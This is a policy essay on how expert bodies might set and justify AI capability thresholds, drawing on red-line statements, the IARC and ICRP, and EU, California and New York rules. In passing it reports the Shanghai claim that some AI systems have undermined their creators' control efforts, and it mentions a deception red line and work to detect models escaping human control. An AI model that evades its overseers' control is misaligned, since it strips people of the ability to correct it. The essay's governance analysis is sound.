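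The later meetings mostly added warnings and proposals for implementing the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, proposes international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, more research on verification, and safety frameworks under which developers would have to show the authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

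The Shanghai signatories also stated that some existing systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Whether any of those systems had crossed the deception line from sixteen months earlier depends on what "consistently" means. The London signatories expected groups outside government with minimal technical skill to gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, a prediction that people can at least partly check.

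### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched a much broader appeal at the United Nations, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asks governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement.

More than 200 people signed before the launch, and the total had passed 300 by mid-2026, including 15 Nobel or Turing laureates and 11 former heads of state or ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer both signed. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had not signed at the launch (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*). Altman and Amodei had backed an earlier statement on AI risk that did not ask for binding rules.

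The organisers don't endorse any particular red lines, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. A signature therefore shows support for an agreement, but not for a specific line. The organisers give examples, which they divide into uses of AI and behaviour of AI systems. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons restricts use and needs no measure of a model's ability. Some of the other examples depend on ability, and a few are more precise than the Beijing lines. One would prohibit deploying systems to manipulate large populations if they demonstrably exceed human experts at persuasion, which makes expert performance the baseline. The example for weapons of mass destruction is looser than its Beijing counterpart, because it covers any system that "facilitates" their development, which might include a good search engine.

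By mid-2026, the campaign for red lines had engaged diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops with representatives of the European Union, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and others. France had made AI safety a priority of its G7 presidency, and Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for guardrails. The campaign's record up to then contains no agreement of the kind it had requested. Governments already had some narrower rules. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and the United States and China had agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons.

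In July 2026, a scientific panel set up by the UN found that companies still defined their own thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the launch of the panel's report, according to UN News (2026).

The campaign's organisers find it encouraging that the same six areas of unacceptable risk, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, came up independently at every workshop. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same campaign convened all six workshops and had already published a list of examples that included many of the same risks.

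### Testing "substantially increase"

The Beijing weapons line can help test how well a red line works as a threshold. Suppose three groups attempt harmless tasks that stand in for designing a weapon. The table gives a hypothetical success rate for each group.

| Group | No AI | Last year's public model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Biology graduates | 10% | 15% | 18% |
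| Experienced teams | 60% | 62% | 66% |

One evaluator considers an increase substantial if the new model at least doubles the chance of success compared with no AI. The model crosses this line because it quadruples the novices' chance. A second evaluator requires an increase of at least 5 percentage points over no AI. The model crosses this line too, but only for the graduates and the experienced teams. A third also requires 5 points but compares the model with last year's, and finds that it stays below the line for every group. All three accept the same data, and the Beijing text doesn't show which of them is wrong.

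The choice of baseline also matters over time. If each new model raises novices' chance of success by a third over the previous one, the chance rises more than fourfold after five releases, even though no single release doubles it.

To turn the line into a threshold, somebody would have to add:

- the people who receive the help, with their training, money and time
- the weapons covered, and whether "design" includes obtaining materials and producing the weapon
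- the tools available to the comparison group
- the measure of the increase, and the size that counts as substantial
- the tasks, the number of participants and the level of confidence required
- the version of the model to test, with or without its safeguards
- who judges the result, and what the developer must do if the model crosses the line.

A version with most of these gaps filled might read:

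> Biology graduates with no weapons training spend eight weeks on a fixed set of harmless tasks that stand in for designing a biological weapon. Half use the model with its refusals switched off, and the other half use only textbooks and the internet, without AI. The model crosses the line unless its developer shows, with 95% confidence, that it raises the share who succeed by less than 5 percentage points.

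The figures are illustrative, but they affect how hard the line is to meet. If 10% of graduates succeed without AI and a model gives no help, the developer would need about 450 people in each group for an 80% chance of proving that the model is below the line. If the limit were 1 percentage point, the developer would need about 11,000 in each group. The Beijing signatories could put the burden of proof on developers in a single sentence because they had not chosen a number. If the limit were strict enough, no developer could afford a large enough study, and the line would in effect ban all models.

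Experts could help with most of the list, but a body with a mandate should decide how large an increase counts as substantial and how much confidence is required, because these are value judgments. The claim that a capability is unacceptable whatever the safeguards is also such a judgment, and scientists' signatures give it no special authority.

### Assessments that report disagreement

Governments have also commissioned scientific assessments of AI that are meant to show where experts disagree. The first was the International AI Safety Report, which the United Kingdom asked Bengio to chair. He has advisers from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

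The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises rules under which the writers should explain where and why experts disagree. They try to reach a consensus, but can record dissenting views if differences remain. Ali notes in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that the report does not recommend policy.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a standing body that the General Assembly established in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms the following February. They were selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Bengio is one of the two co-chairs. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy.

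The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, presents the panel's first findings. It reports that employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel attributes the difference to the two countries' institutions. Because it reports both results instead of only declaring that AI threatens young workers' jobs, readers can consider whether the studies' methods also differ.

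The panel is less open about disagreements among its own members. They affirm a "broad consensus" without having to endorse every point. As with a signed statement, readers can't tell from the disclaimer who rejected what.

The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* covers an event in New York on 21 September 2026 where three members spoke about how to discuss AI risk. A former Anthropic employee had recently claimed that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and don't know. The journalist Maria Ressa objected to a debate in which AI is either about to destroy humanity or hardly matters. Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they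 can only "plausibly extrapolate", on which experts still disagree.

Bengio's distinction is useful for reading the statements he has signed. Other researchers can examine the evidence for the Shanghai claim that some systems already undermine their creators' control, while the London prediction about the coming year is an extrapolation. Signatories endorse both in the same way, even if they are almost certain of one and think the other only somewhat likely.

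### The case for and against signed statements

Statements are especially useful when governments distrust each other, because the signatories can agree without any government making a concession. The Beijing signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, as well as leading Western scientists. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that talks between states are inevitably political, while exchanges led by scientists have made global safety discussions less so. Officials may also find it easier to consider a proposal that did not come from a rival government.

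Scientists' statements are also quick to produce. The Beijing participants agreed on their red lines at a two-day meeting, whereas the UN panel's preliminary report came out more than ten months after the General Assembly founded the panel.

A statement can then become a focal point, a proposal that negotiators converge on because it stands out and everyone has heard of it. It doesn't need to be precise to get negotiations started. This seems to have happened among campaigners, since the Global Call's organisers cite the Beijing statement as a precedent and include self-replication among their examples. The evidence for governments is thinner. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account of the Venice meeting, contains a claim that many governments, including China's, have drawn on the dialogues in making policy, but the claim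 comes from an interested party.

The main objection is that the signatories are a selected group. Three hundred signatures could represent 75% of 400 people asked or 10% of 3,000. It also matters who is invited to the meetings that produce the statements. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, aims to make such meetings as effective as possible at reducing large-scale risks from advanced AI. That purpose is reasonable, but it gives organisers little reason to invite people who doubt that the risks are serious. A series of statements is also not independent confirmation when the same people keep signing. Bengio helped convene the dialogues, signed the Global Call, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

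The need for signatures also encourages vague wording. If one participant would prohibit a model that raises novices' success by 2 percentage points and another would allow any increase below 20, both can sign a text that prohibits a "substantial" increase. A Delphi panel would have recorded both numbers, but the signatories will discover their disagreement only when somebody has to apply the line, perhaps to a model about to go on sale.

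Organisers could fix part of this without losing much speed. Before drafting begins, each participant could privately state what increase they would consider unacceptable and how likely they think a model is to provide it within two years. The organisers would publish the spread of answers with the statement, along with the number of attendees who did not sign.

The Global Call's organisers have also suggested that the UN panel publish a brief on scientific consensus about technically clear and verifiable red lines. Choosing the lines would fall outside the panel's mandate, but it could report which of the proposed lines testers can already check, how far experts disagree about the others, and what each missing definition would change, so that governments would know what they were agreeing to.

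## Standing expert bodies in cancer and radiation protection as models

A panel that meets once usually disbands before anyone applies its threshold, and people who sign a statement have no duty to revise it. Cancer research and radiation protection instead rely on permanent bodies that have developed written rules over decades. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), judges whether something can cause cancer but sets no limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends limits on how much radiation people may receive.

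### How IARC classifies a substance

IARC publishes its findings in volumes called Monographs. They cover chemicals, but also viruses, radiation and even occupations, all of which it calls agents. In the current Preamble to the series, IARC (2019) sets out the procedure:

1. About every five years, an advisory group reviews nominations from scientists, government agencies and the public, and recommends agents to study. IARC chooses from this list but can add an urgent case.
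2. About a year before a meeting, IARC announces the agents and asks for data and experts. It picks a working group of specialists without conflicts of interest, most of whom have published relevant research.
3. IARC's staff search the literature. The working group checks the selection, judges the quality of each study and drafts summaries. Somebody with no connection to a study writes or reviews its summary.
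4. The group meets for about eight days. Separate subgroups rate the evidence from people, from animals and on mechanisms, meaning how the agent acts in the body.
5. The whole group revises the ratings, and the chair proposes an overall classification under a written rule.
6. IARC publishes a summary within a few weeks and the full monograph, with the group's reasoning, about nine months after the meeting.

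Everyone who attends, including IARC's staff, first declares their employment, consulting, research funding and public statements on the subject. IARC publishes the names and a summary of these interests two months before the meeting, so that outsiders can point out anything missing. If the group needs the knowledge of someone with a conflict of interest, that person can attend as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussion and may help write about how people are exposed to the agent, but they can't write about the cancer data or take part in the ratings. These rules are stricter than the NRC's guidance for nuclear waste panels, which lets experts with conflicts give estimates alongside other experts who balance them.

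The working group generally considers only studies that anyone can read. A pesticide company can submit unpublished research through a regulator, but the group will use it only if the company makes enough detail public for others to check the methods and results.

Each rating has a written definition. Human evidence is "sufficient" if the studies establish that the agent causes cancer and that chance, bias and other causes are unlikely explanations. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the group can't rule out those explanations. It is "inadequate" if the studies are too few, too poor or too inconsistent to support a conclusion. Animal evidence is usually "sufficient" only if the agent increases cancers in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence can be "strong", "limited" or "inadequate". The table shows how the ratings combine.

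| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, from exposed people | Group 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything else | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, from human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2A |
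| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in other experiments, limited or inadequate | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2B |

Almost everything else goes into Group 3, "not classifiable". But an agent can reach Group 2A because it closely resembles a known carcinogen, and the working group discounts animal tumours that arise through a mechanism that doesn't operate in humans.

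The rule makes it easy to see what a dispute is about. If a critic thinks an agent belongs in Group 2B instead of 2A, the table shows which rating would have to change. The ratings themselves still require judgment, because specialists can disagree about whether they have ruled out bias "with reasonable confidence".

IARC working groups aim for consensus rather than holding a formal vote. IARC defines consensus as broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity, and the chair may poll members when agreement isn't apparent. IARC doesn't release drafts because they could mislead readers about what the group finally decided. That is a fair reason to withhold drafts, but IARC could still publish how many members supported each final rating.

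### A hazard finding is not a limit

The groups reflect the strength of the evidence that an agent causes cancer, not how dangerous the agent is. Suppose hundreds of studies show that chemical A raises a person's lifetime chance of cancer from 40% to 40.1%, while a few weak studies suggest that chemical B raises it to 50%. A belongs in Group 1 and B perhaps in Group 2B, even though B may be much more dangerous.

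IARC identifies hazards even when the risk appears low, partly because exposure levels in many populations are unknown. It does not extrapolate from high doses to low ones, recommend exposure limits or advise governments on regulation. In 2019 it changed the title of the Monographs from the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards" to match what the programme does.

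An agent goes in Group 3 when the evidence supports no other category, so the classification doesn't mean that the agent is safe. By July 2026, Group 3 contained 498 of the 1,060 classified agents, according to the counts in ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026). An AI body would need a similar category, so that companies could not present a lack of evidence about a model as a finding of safety.

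### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

In 2015, IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, while EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate* (Portier, 2016) sides with IARC and argues that EFSA's evaluation had serious scientific flaws. But some of the disagreement arose before either panel had judged any studies.

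IARC assessed glyphosate and products containing it, while EFSA assessed only glyphosate itself, as the Lincoln Daily News reported. The distinction between hazard and risk only partly explains the agencies' disagreement, though some specialists argued that both could be right because IARC assesses hazard and EFSA assesses risk. EFSA does assess risk, and it introduced a limit on short-term intake of glyphosate in the same review, but it also concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard.

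EFSA also considered some studies that IARC had not, which it called one reason for their different conclusions, according to the Irish Examiner's *Variance in expert views on whether the herbicide glyphosate is carcinogenic*. GreenFacts explains that IARC included industry studies only when enough detail was public, which ruled out some animal studies. Bayer, which makes glyphosate products and so has an interest in the comparison, quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency as writing in 2019 that it had used 15 animal cancer studies where IARC had considered 8. Excluding studies that outsiders can't check protects against hidden flaws, but it can also distort the result, for example if researchers are more likely to publish studies that find harm.

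The agencies drew different conclusions even when they had the same evidence. Germany's risk assessment agency, which led the European review, accepted IARC's rating of the human evidence as "limited" but took a "more cautious view" of what it meant, according to The Ecologist's *EFSA and EU member states vs. WHO on glyphosate as carcinogen*. All but one of the experts from EU member states agreed that neither the human nor the animal studies showed that glyphosate causes cancer.

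For the human studies, this is compatible with IARC's rating of "limited", which means that a causal link is credible but not established. IARC's rule counts a credible link towards the verdict "probably carcinogenic", while the European experts saw no proof of a link and called the hazard unlikely, so this part of the dispute is about the burden of proof. The animal studies can decide the classification. Under the current rule, an agent with limited human evidence belongs in Group 2A if the animal evidence is sufficient, but drops to 2B if it isn't and the mechanistic evidence isn't strong either.

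The two verdicts alone can't show how much each difference contributed. To find out, organisers would have to ask both panels the same question, first with the public evidence and then with all of it. Suppose two AI panels set these cut scores on the test with 20 hacking tasks:

| | Public evidence only | Public and company evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 12 | 14 |
| Panel B | 15 | 17 |

The company's evidence raises both cut scores by two tasks, and the panels differ by three tasks whichever evidence they use. If the public saw only Panel A's first result and Panel B's second, it might attribute the whole five-task gap to secret evidence, although most of the gap comes from the panels' differing judgment. The panels have to judge the public evidence first because experts can't forget what a company has shown them.

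Conflicting announcements also cause confusion that better analysis would not prevent. A joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency reached conclusions in 2004 and 2011 that were the opposite of IARC's, so the WHO appeared to contradict itself. Under a procedure updated in 2026, IARC and WHO headquarters coordinate the timing of announcements and, where appropriate, explain how a hazard finding relates to risk assessment.

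### How the ICRP turns evidence into dose limits

The ICRP is an independent charity created in 1928 by an international congress of radiologists. When it issued its current main recommendations in 2007, it had a main commission of 13 people and five committees on subjects such as radiation effects and medical uses. Task groups, usually made up mostly of outside specialists, write the drafts, and the main commission reviews and approves them. The 2007 recommendations took eight years and went through two rounds of public consultation. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency alone held seven workshops on them and assessed four drafts in detail.

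High doses of radiation damage tissue, but only above a certain dose, so a limit below that dose can prevent the damage completely. Cancer is harder to deal with because the ICRP assumes that no dose is entirely safe. Under its linear no-threshold model, the added chance of cancer below about 100 millisieverts a year rises in direct proportion to the dose. (The sievert measures dose with adjustments for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of each organ, and a millisievert is a thousandth of it.) For fatal cancer, the ICRP uses a rounded figure of 5% per sievert:

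$$\text{added risk} = 0.05 \times \text{dose in sieverts}$$

A dose of 1 millisievert therefore adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000, and 20 millisieverts about 1 in 1,000. These are population averages and don't apply to any particular person.

Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. By the time of the 2007 recommendations, researchers had tracked deaths among them for 47 years. The survivors received their doses all at once, often at high levels, so the ICRP halves the cancer risk for low doses received slowly. It calls this factor of 2 a "broad whole number judgement". An American committee that combined data on the survivors and on animals chose 1.5. If the ICRP had used 1.5, its risk estimate would have been a third higher, and a limit based on the same tolerable risk would have been 15 millisieverts instead of 20.

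The French Academies disputed the linear model in 2005, arguing that there is a practical threshold below which radiation doesn't cause cancer. The ICRP considers the model plausible and prudent, but concedes that evidence to verify it beyond doubt is unlikely to appear, so it advises against predicting deaths by multiplying tiny doses by huge populations. AI panels face the same temptation to multiply a minute chance of misuse per person by hundreds of millions of users.

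If harm rises steadily from zero, no measurement can show where to set a limit. In 1977, ICRP tried comparing the risk to radiation workers with the rate of fatal accidents in other industries. In its 1990 recommendations, it wrote that it chose limits so that continued exposure just above them could reasonably be called "unacceptable" in normal circumstances. It acknowledged that this involves social judgments and that health considerations alone can't determine the number. By 2007 it was considering several attributes of risk together, and accepted that societies might weigh them differently.

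The table gives the main limits, including a later change for the eye, as listed in ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*.

| Dose to | Workers, per year | Public, per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 20 millisieverts on average over 5 years, and never more than 50 | 1 millisievert | Keep the risk of cancer and hereditary harm below an intolerable level |
| Lens of the eye | 20 on average over 5 years, and never more than 50 | 15 | Prevent tissue damage |
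| Skin | 500 | 50 | Prevent tissue damage |
| Hands and feet | 500 | None | Prevent tissue damage |

The whole-body limit for workers is 20 times the limit for the public, mostly because of a judgment about how much risk each group should have to accept. The ICRP estimates that radiation does only about 1.4 times as much harm per unit of dose to the whole population, which includes children, as to adult workers. The ICRP asks for judgments about acceptable risk to be kept separate from scientific estimates whenever possible, but the same commission approves both, and most of its members in 2007 were biologists, doctors or physicists.

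ICRP has tried to correct the misreading that its dose limits separate safe doses from dangerous ones. Employers and regulators are supposed to keep doses as far below the limits as is reasonable, given the cost. The limits don't apply to patients, because restricting a scan or a course of radiotherapy could do more harm than good.

Accidents need another kind of limit, since nobody knows whether the dose will occur. The ICRP multiplies the yearly chance of an accident by the chance that the resulting dose would kill the person exposed. For members of the public, it recommends that the result not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of giving someone a dose that carries a 5% risk of death would be at five times this limit. Limits on accident risk are closer to the problem of AI disasters than ordinary dose limits are. But the ICRP cautions that estimates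 of the total chance of an accident can be badly wrong, because nobody can foresee every unlikely event that might start one.

### From recommendation to law

The ICRP's recommendations become binding only when governments adopt them, often through international safety standards or European directives. This gives each country a chance to examine them. In advice that the UK government published on the 2007 recommendations, reviewers discussed evidence that cataracts could form at lower doses than previously thought. The ICRP had already said that it was reviewing the eye dose limit for workers, and it later cut the limit from 150 millisieverts a year to 20.

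A government can also keep its dose limits and change the policy behind them. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed keeping the American limits but replacing the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". The proposal followed an executive order that criticised the scientific basis of the linear model, but according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the draft keeps that model. If doses below the limit still carry some risk, dropping the principle leaves employers with less reason to reduce that risk.

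### What would work for AI

Written rules for weighing evidence would transfer well to AI. An AI body could treat trials with people much as IARC treats human studies, attacks on realistic simulated networks much as it treats animal studies, and benchmark scores much as it treats mechanistic evidence. It might call a capability "established" if good trials show it, "probable" if both simulations and benchmarks point to it, and "possible" if only one does. As with a pooling rule, the body would have to fix these definitions in advance.

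IARC's way of handling conflicts of interest would also suit AI, where company staff often know a model best. Staff could explain how the model works and how people use it, then leave the ratings to others. This would leave fewer experts to do the rating, but a standing body, unlike a panel that meets once, can train its members over several years.

Scheduled revision is useful too, though for AI it would have to be much faster. IARC takes about 21 months from announcing its review of an agent to publishing the monograph. The best scores on Cybench more than quadrupled in less time than that, so a review of a single model at IARC's pace would be out of date by the time it was published.

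A standing body would have difficulty assessing AI models because a company can retrain a model or give it new tools within weeks, whereas a chemical such as benzene stays the same while scientists study it. The body could avoid part of this problem by assessing levels of ability instead of individual models. The level "can steal a file from 10 of 100 well-defended companies" means the same thing whichever model reaches it, although the resulting harm would change as defences improve. The body could revise its estimate of that harm once a year, and testers could assign each new model a level as it appeared.

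No group of people affected by AI can provide decades of data as the atomic bomb survivors have, and nothing can quickly replace such data. An AI body would therefore have to rely on default assumptions more than the ICRP does. It could at least copy the ICRP's practice of stating each assumption, acknowledging what it would take to verify it, and explaining why it seems prudent.

IARC's rule of relying on publicly available evidence would be the hardest to keep. Much of the best evidence on dangerous capabilities belongs to the AI companies, and publishing it in full could help attackers. A body that read only open literature would miss evidence on the newest models, and its findings could differ from the companies' because they used different evidence, as happened with glyphosate. The cleared subpanel suggested earlier for classified evidence would also help with company evidence, if the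 body published its ratings both with and without the restricted results.

### Expert bodies that already exist for AI

The closest counterpart with a role in enforcing a law is the EU's Scientific Panel, which helps apply the AI Act to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the June 2026 appointment of the panel's 60 members. Members serve renewable two-year terms, publish declarations of interest and must have no conflicts of interest involving AI providers. They include Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the proposal to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds.

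artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes the panel's powers. Members advise on how to test models and on which ones pose "systemic risk", a legal category that brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks. A simple majority can issue a formal alert about a model, which allows the Commission to demand information, run tests and require measures. If a third of the members (20 people) agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request documents from a company, though the Commission may refuse.

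None of this lets the panel set a capability threshold. If a model's training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the Act presumes that it has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk category. This is a compute threshold, the kind that most divided respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, after an alert or on other grounds, but the panel cannot.

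The panel can still influence thresholds because it helps develop the tests. It also seems able to react faster than IARC. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models, whether humans can still monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that the Commission also hired outside specialists in late 2025, awarding contracts to METR, the testing company EquiStamp and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. The reported contracts are for tools and support meant to help officials recognise when a model may be escaping human control. They do not give the contractors authority to decide how much risk is too much.

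In practice, the difference may be smaller than it looks. If a contractor builds a test and suggests a cut score, the score that should cause concern, busy officials may adopt it without asking anyone else. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Under rules like IARC's, the Commission would have to decide whether that work was a conflict of interest and, if so, let METR explain its tests but not rate the results. The Commission could also ask the Scientific Panel to review any proposed cut score before officials use it.

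The UN panel is closer to IARC, since it assesses evidence without prescribing policy. Unlike the ICRP, none of these bodies recommends a limit and states the judgment about tolerable risk behind it. But the ICRP has no legal mandate to set limits either, and its recommendations became the basis of national laws because regulators chose to adopt them. The EU's panel already advises on classifying models and publishes its opinions, so it could recommend capability thresholds without new legislation if the Commission asked it to. The Commission, or the legislators it answers to, would first have to say how much risk it would tolerate.

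## Publishing the reasons for a threshold

Someone who doubts an IARC classification can dispute a particular rating in the monograph, but critics of an AI company's threshold usually have little more than its wording to argue with. Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, pointed out that most proposed thresholds had come from companies, "with little explanation of how they were arrived at".

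### What an outsider needs

To check a threshold, an outsider needs:

- the threat scenario, including the attacker's resources and the target's defences
- the evidence pack that the experts read
- the exact questions they answered
- the panel's members and their interests
- each expert's estimate and reasons, without a name attached
- the pooling rule, and when the organisers chose it
- any dissents, including objections to the questions or the pooling rule
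- the value judgment about how much harm is tolerable, and who made it
- the findings that would lead to a revision.

Suppose a regulator publishes this threshold:

> A model needs stronger safeguards if it solves at least 11 of 20 hacking tasks.

Nobody outside could tell whether 11 is too high or too low. With reasons, and with the invented figures from the earlier example, the same threshold might read:

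> A model needs stronger safeguards if it solves at least 11 of 20 hacking tasks. The regulator is concerned that people with no security training will use a model to steal files from companies with about 500 employees. It decided that a model that lets them succeed at 10 of 100 such companies is too dangerous without those safeguards, because the likely losses exceed the cost of the safeguards. Four experts estimated how many of the tasks a model with exactly that ability would solve. The two who have worked for AI companies answered 14 and 18, and the other two answered 11 and 13. The organisers had decided in advance to use the mean, which was 14. The expert who answered 18 objects that the tasks are much easier than attacks on real networks. The regulator set the threshold at 11 instead of 14 so that a model with this ability would score below it by chance in only about 5% of tests. The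 panel will meet again within a year, or sooner if someone uses a model that scored below 11 for such a theft. The annexes contain the evidence, the questions, the experts' reasons, and a list of the experts' names and interests.

Once the reasons are published, critics can make specific objections. One might point out that the experts with company ties gave an average of 16 and the others an average of 12, and that a higher figure suits the companies because it delays the safeguards. On a panel of four, chance alone would give those two experts the two highest answers one time in six, so the difference doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason to ask for a larger panel. A critic who accepts all four estimates but thinks 10 companies in 100 is too many should complain to the regulator rather than the specialists.

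Publishing the reasons is useful even when the figures are weak. Anterola and colleagues explain that their $500 billion baseline for cybercrime draws on a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. The baseline includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property. They also warn that it is a yearly total, whereas the $1 billion limit in California's law applies to a single incident. Readers can therefore see that any comparison between the two figures is rough.

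### Karnofsky's criteria

Karnofsky calls capability thresholds "tripwires". He did not blame the companies for the missing explanations, because researching every part of a framework thoroughly could take years, during which AI might advance quickly. His paper was an early public attempt to argue for particular thresholds, and he proposed five criteria for choosing them:

1. A plausible threat model connects the capability to a risk that society doesn't already face.
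2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards. If the safeguards are easy, nobody needs to commit to them in advance.
3. Without those safeguards, there is a "nontrivial" chance of more than $100 billion in damage, a "substantial" chance of more than $10 billion, or both.
4. The description is clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that testers could in principle run.
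5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

He then described six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on making and releasing one, and helping a state with moderate resources deploy far more damaging ones. Two concern cyberattacks: greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources, and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws. The other two are making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, and automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

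A limit eval for the first candidate might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. This would be slow and expensive, so companies would mostly use cheaper tests, designed so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. Outsiders could then criticise a cheaper test by asking for evidence that failing it predicts failing the limit eval.

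The criteria explain why a capability belongs on the list better than they show where the threshold should be. Karnofsky gives amounts of damage but no probabilities. If "nontrivial" means 1% and "substantial" means 10%, either condition implies an expected loss of at least $1 billion, and if they mean 5% and 50%, at least $5 billion. Several of the candidates also depend on the word "dramatically". Karnofsky presents the candidates as a sketch meant to provoke discussion. A panel could use his criteria to choose its questions, then estimate the missing numbers.

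A capability must meet all five of OpenAI's published criteria before the company treats it as relevant to risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These criteria help explain why OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, but not why the Critical threshold requires exploits in "many" systems instead of, say, three.

### What the law requires

Companies now have legal reasons to publish at least part of this material. The most detailed text is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. In the United States, California's SB 53 is in force as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026),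 takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Threshold | Justification | Who sees it | What companies may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Required, in measurable tiers based on capabilities | Required | The EU's AI Office sees the framework in full. The public sees a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. | From the public, details that would weaken security and sensitive commercial information |
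| California | A description of how the company approaches "defining and assessing" thresholds | Required only for material changes to the framework | The public | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws |
| New York | The same, but "in detail" | Required only for material changes to the framework | The public | The same as in California |

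The EU Code covers more of the list than either American law. A company has to justify its tiers and explain how using them keeps the risk acceptable. It must estimate when its models will pass the next tier and state the assumptions behind the estimate. Before releasing a model, it also sends the AI Office a report that includes the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the company has to update the report. The conditions are in effect revision triggers, although they apply to the argument about a particular model and not to the threshold.

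The Code lists expert interviews and panels as one possible source of information, but its main gap is that it does not require companies to publish the questions, the individual estimates or the pooling rule. The public also sees much less than the AI Office does, because the published summary of a model report need only include "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. A regulator could therefore find a weak argument that an independent researcher would never see.

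An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A company that sets its threshold at 11 tasks must describe its approach to defining thresholds, but the law doesn't explicitly require it to justify the number 11. If it later raises the threshold to 14, and this is a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Companies therefore have to explain changes more fully than their original choices. When a company redacts information, it must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

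New York's law has nearly the same wording, but its phrase "in detail" makes a vague description harder to defend. A new office in the state's financial regulator may require further publications and ask companies to send it their frameworks. A company that doesn't publish a compliant framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue.

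A later bill with the same title, introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026, would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". If it passes, a public body would have to decide what level of risk is unreasonable, a value judgment that companies currently make themselves.

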